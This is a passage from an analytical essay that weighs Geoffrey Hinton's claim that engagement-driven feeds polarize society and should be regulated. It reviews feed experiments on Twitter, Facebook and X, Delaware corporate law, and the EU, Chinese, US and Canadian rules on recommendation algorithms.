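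Together with the experiments, this makes a strong case against blaming personalized feeds for political division in the United States. Americans were dividing before most of them had such a feed, and the division grew fastest among people who seldom saw one. When researchers changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people in an election season, hostility between the parties did not change. Television may be part of the explanation, since older Americans watch a lot of it, and Hinton's own example of people with whom he shares almost no reality was the audience of Fox News.

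The trend argument is also limited because it covers a period when many of the systems Hinton describes were new or didn't exist. Twitter, as X was then called, introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, the same year Google's engineers described their neural networks for YouTube. Many older people have since come online. Comparing age groups also can't show that feeds had no effect on younger people, since something else may have affected older people even more.

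A deeper difficulty is that a feed can affect people who never use it. If posts that provoke indignation spread furthest, politicians may learn to write them, and newspapers and television may then cover those politicians. A retired man without an internet connection would hear angrier politics every evening, but the survey data would list him as someone social media hadn't reached.

The same problem affects the experiments, which compare two groups of people living in the same country at the same time. If feeds have made politics coarser for everyone, both groups are affected, and comparing them won't reveal the change. A trial could therefore find no effect on individuals either because the platform had changed the whole country or because it had no effect. Critics who claim society-wide effects still need evidence of them.

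These trials weaken Hinton's premise about society in one respect. Over weeks or months, the feeds didn't increase people's dislike of the other side, and making a feed less one-sided didn't reduce it. There is better evidence that feeds can change opinions on issues, but it comes mainly from one platform in one summer. His claim about shared reality has been tested the least. Facebook users who saw less from their own side were no less likely to believe false claims, but none of these experiments measured whether people with different feeds still knew about the same events.

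## Hinton's call for regulation and what it would require

Hinton expresses none of this uncertainty in his advice to governments. He told Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that politicians already understand the problem with feeds showing people more and more extreme things, and that they "just need to get on and regulate it". He makes his case in a few minutes of The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), where he talks mostly about capitalism and says little about software.

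### Making profit depend on being useful

Hinton thinks capitalism needs strong rules. Companies will try to make as much money as possible, so the rules should let them do it only in ways that are good for people in general. Companies complain that regulation makes them less efficient, and he agrees. In his view, the whole point of regulation is to stop them from making money in ways that hurt society.

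Hinton said Google Search needed no regulation because it just made information available, but that YouTube, which Google also owns, needs it because it shows people adverts and increasingly extreme things. Both products make their money from advertising, so the profit motive alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that Search can earn money by helping people find something and leave, while YouTube earns more the longer they stay. Search is still an awkward example of a product that needed no rules, because a US federal judge found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

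Bartlett asked who would decide what hurts society. Hinton said that was the job of politicians, but that it works badly if companies own the politicians. He mocked the US education secretary for calling AI "A1", but he thinks politicians understand feeds well enough.

They also discussed an advertisement that technology companies had been running in the United States, warning that regulating AI would hurt the country in its competition with China. Hinton agreed that it would, but said a country has to decide whether it wants to compete by doing a lot of harm to its own society. He conceded more than he needed to on feeds, because a rule about how Facebook ranks posts would not obviously slow AI research, and China already regulates recommendation systems more heavily than the United States does.

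Hinton did not name a law, regulator or ranking rule. A law or regulation would have to define "extreme" and specify whether a platform breaks the rule by showing one extreme video, by showing many, or by showing a person increasingly extreme videos. A rule against the third is closest to his complaint, but it might change little because audits of YouTube since 2019 have found only slight escalation on average.

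Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, made the same principle more concrete in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He compared platforms to coal plants that pollute "the social fabric" and said they should pay for the damage, including polarization. He also wanted platforms to be responsible for what they recommend, as a newspaper is for what it prints.

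A levy is one way this could work. In the worked example, 100 showings produced 20 minutes of viewing for the calm report and 27 for the indignant clip. If advertising income rises in proportion to viewing time, a 30% levy on income from the clip would leave the platform with the income from 18.9 minutes of viewing, so the report would become more profitable to show. The levy wouldn't require banning the clip, but an official would have to decide that the levy applied to the clip and not to the report.

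### Whether companies have to maximize profit

Hinton said that companies do whatever makes more profit because they are "legally obliged to do that". This is a common overstatement of what the law requires, but Delaware courts do expect directors to serve shareholders, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a Delaware corporation. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a judge struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site Craigslist, whose controlling owners had argued that the defence protected the site's public-service culture.

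But directors have wide discretion over how to serve shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, judges generally won't second-guess a decision directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. If Alphabet's board decided to recommend calmer videos, it could say this would protect the company's reputation and keep advertisers happy. A shareholder who sued over the lost clicks would very probably lose. YouTube already gave up views when it switched its recommendations to favor watch time.

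The law doesn't force companies to protect society either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors were pursuing its profits at the expense of the wider economy, and therefore of its shareholders' other investments. The Delaware court dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. Canadian law is somewhat more permissive. Directors there owe their duty to the corporation itself, and since 2019 a federal statute has expressly allowed them to consider consumers, the environment and other interests.

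The law leaves executives a choice, so they are responsible for what they tell their systems to maximize. When Hinton mentioned the legal obligation, Bartlett suggested that "we almost can't blame the company", which would be fair if executives had no choice. Hinton's case for regulation doesn't depend on the legal claim, because competition creates enough pressure. A platform that calms its feed may lose viewers to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes that risk.

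### Showing people the other side

Hinton came closest to proposing a remedy when he talked about showing people balanced things, but he didn't explain what "balanced" meant. The obvious interpretation is that people should see more content from their political opponents, but this can go wrong.

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017 they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the other side, which the researchers didn't disclose in advance.

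Republicans became more conservative, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy opinions among all those invited, including those who declined. The estimate was 0.60 points for those who could answer every question about the messages, but only 53 Republicans could. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but this change could easily have been due to chance.

Bail and colleagues couldn't determine why this happened. They had paid people to read messages they might otherwise have ignored, and the messages came from prominent partisans, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters. A Republican who hears from a Democratic neighbour might react differently.

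Later evidence doesn't suggest that such backfiring is a general rule. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-month experiment on Facebook in which news from the other side reduced affective polarization. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects* (2022) also reports little backfiring. The Facebook result is compatible with the Twitter one because Bail's team measured opinions on issues, and someone can become more conservative while disliking Democrats less. But when Meta reduced like-minded content on Facebook in 2020, neither kind of polarization changed measurably. There is little evidence to support a law requiring equal time for both sides.

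### Asking people what they want

A platform could instead rank posts by what people say they want to see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

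Tweets chosen by the algorithm were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Reading the algorithm's choices made people feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. These results support Hinton's premise about psychology better than the YouTube audits could, because the researchers measured anger directly. But people said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Hinton told Bartlett that people "love to be indignant", whereas these users often seem to have engaged with material they would rather not have seen.

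Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, but mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The list made the feed more pleasant and possibly more of an echo chamber. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell and people did not see more material from their own side.

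This third list was simulated from a pool of only about 20 tweets per person. Participants reported their feelings immediately after each tweet, so the experiment can't show whether those feelings lasted. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

A more recent study suggests why engagement and stated wishes differ. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to conflict with them (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in a second study the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans'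 values.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People often reply to posts they disagree with, and X may count a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The algorithm would then show users more of the posts they argue with. The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally. If it is right, the result would differ from Hinton's echo chamber, because users would keep seeing opposing views. A platform could respond by giving replies less weight, which wouldn't require anyone to judge the politics of a post.

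### Turning down the hostility

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues went further and changed people's real feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened X, the extension sent the feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for political violence, distrust of others and hostility towards the other party. The model flagged posts that expressed at least four.

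After three days of ordinary use, the researchers changed the feeds for a week. In one experiment they pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In the other they inserted extra flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. People then rated their feelings about the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The effects were similar for both parties.

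Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates two degrees with about three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison indicates scale, but it doesn't mean that one week undid three years of damage. The true effect of seeing less hostility could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants used X on a computer, had feeds at least 5% political, and answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow, persist or fade.

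The result may be consistent with the 2020 Facebook experiments. If the standard deviation is around 20 degrees, as it often is on scales like this, a two-degree change is about 0.1 standard deviations, slightly less than the smallest effect the Facebook trial on like-minded sources could rule out. The interventions also differed, since Piccardi's team picked out hostile posts and the Facebook trial did not select posts by tone.

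It is still unclear whether a better feed would get fewer clicks, as Hinton predicted. People who saw less hostility liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Neither these differences nor the change in time spent was statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. If they are real, they would matter a great deal to a company, since YouTube's engineers pay attention to changes of a fraction of one per cent. Flagged posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, which counts against Hinton's view.

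### What the law already requires

The European rules Hinton mentioned to Bartlett, which exempt military uses, are in the EU's AI Act. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is closer to what he wants. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks" each year, including harm to civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, which can include changing their recommendation systems. They must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

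The act sets no limit on polarization, and its early enforcement has mostly concerned other matters. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the act, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of the platform's recommendation system, including a planned switch to one based on the company's Grok model. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another.

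Since March 2022, China has required platforms to let users switch off personalized recommendations. The same rules forbid algorithms that encourage addiction and direct companies to promote "mainstream" values. In late 2024 the country's internet regulator began a campaign against "information cocoons", a common Chinese term for something close to filter bubbles. On paper, these measures address the problem Hinton describes more directly than anything in Europe, but the government behind them censors its opponents and decides which values are mainstream.

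In the United States, Reason's *In Defense of Algorithms* lists several bills from 2019 to 2022 that would have discouraged or barred platforms from using algorithms to choose what people see. None became law. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which two senators introduced in November 2025, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injuries or deaths caused by their recommendations, but it would not cover hostility among citizens.

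American lawmakers have got further with rules for children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalized "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent agrees, and a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and its personalized feed, broke the Digital Services Act. Such rules apply to all content, political or not, which makes them easier to defend. They might reduce the time teenagers spend on feeds, but they do little about adults who get angry about the news every evening.

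One obstacle to an American law on political division is Section 230, a 1996 provision that prevents courts from treating platforms as the publisher of what their users post. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalize the killer, but a federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked her claim. Another appeals court had decided in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that recommendations were TikTok's own speech, and allowed part of a lawsuit over a child's death to continue.

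Congress could change Section 230 by ordinary legislation, but not the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting how platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court's majority said that a state can't interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law requiring balanced feeds would conflict with that principle. The majority left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Platforms have a reason to call their rankings neutral when they seek to avoid liability under Section 230, but they have to call them editorial judgments to claim First Amendment protection.

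In Canada, where Hinton lives, the government introduced an Online Harms Act in 2024 that covered harms such as incitement to violence and hatred, but not polarization. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Another Canadian law, the Online Streaming Act, lets the broadcasting regulator require services to promote Canadian programmes but forbids it from requiring a specific algorithm. *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment* (Dubois and Renna, 2023) advises policymakers to drop both metaphors, since few people live in such bubbles, and to concentrate on making platforms transparent and accountable.

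### Who decides what is extreme

The main objection to Hinton's proposal is that governments would end up judging political speech. Suffragettes and anti-apartheid campaigners looked extreme to many people in their own time. Even Piccardi's carefully designed filter includes opposition to cooperation between the parties among its eight criteria for demoting posts, though a voter can have honest reasons for wanting their party to refuse a compromise. The filter demoted only posts that met at least four criteria, but a government could choose different criteria or lower the threshold. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team didn't remove any posts because "there might be censorship concerns".

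Reason also argues that restricting algorithms could make feeds worse, because algorithms demote hateful and false material. The 2020 trials partly support this. Chronological feeds contained more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they also contained less incivility.

Supporters of regulation can reply that many rules don't require an official to judge any post. A law can make companies reveal what their algorithms maximize, give researchers data, and let users choose another feed. It could also require companies to test major changes for effects on hostility and publish the results. Such rules are easier to defend in court, but there is less reason to expect them to reduce division. In the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, moving people to a chronological feed did not make them less polarized. Demoting hostile posts produced the most promising result, but a democratic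 government would have the most trouble imposing that kind of ranking.

One way around this is to let people choose a filter. Piccardi's extension worked without X's cooperation, and Stanford University reports that the team has published the code so that others can build ranking systems. A law could require platforms to allow such tools to work, including on phones, without specifying how they should rank political posts. Users could then demote hostile posts, follow a newspaper's selection or keep their current feed. But Hinton thinks most people enjoy being indignant, and those people would have the least reason to switch.
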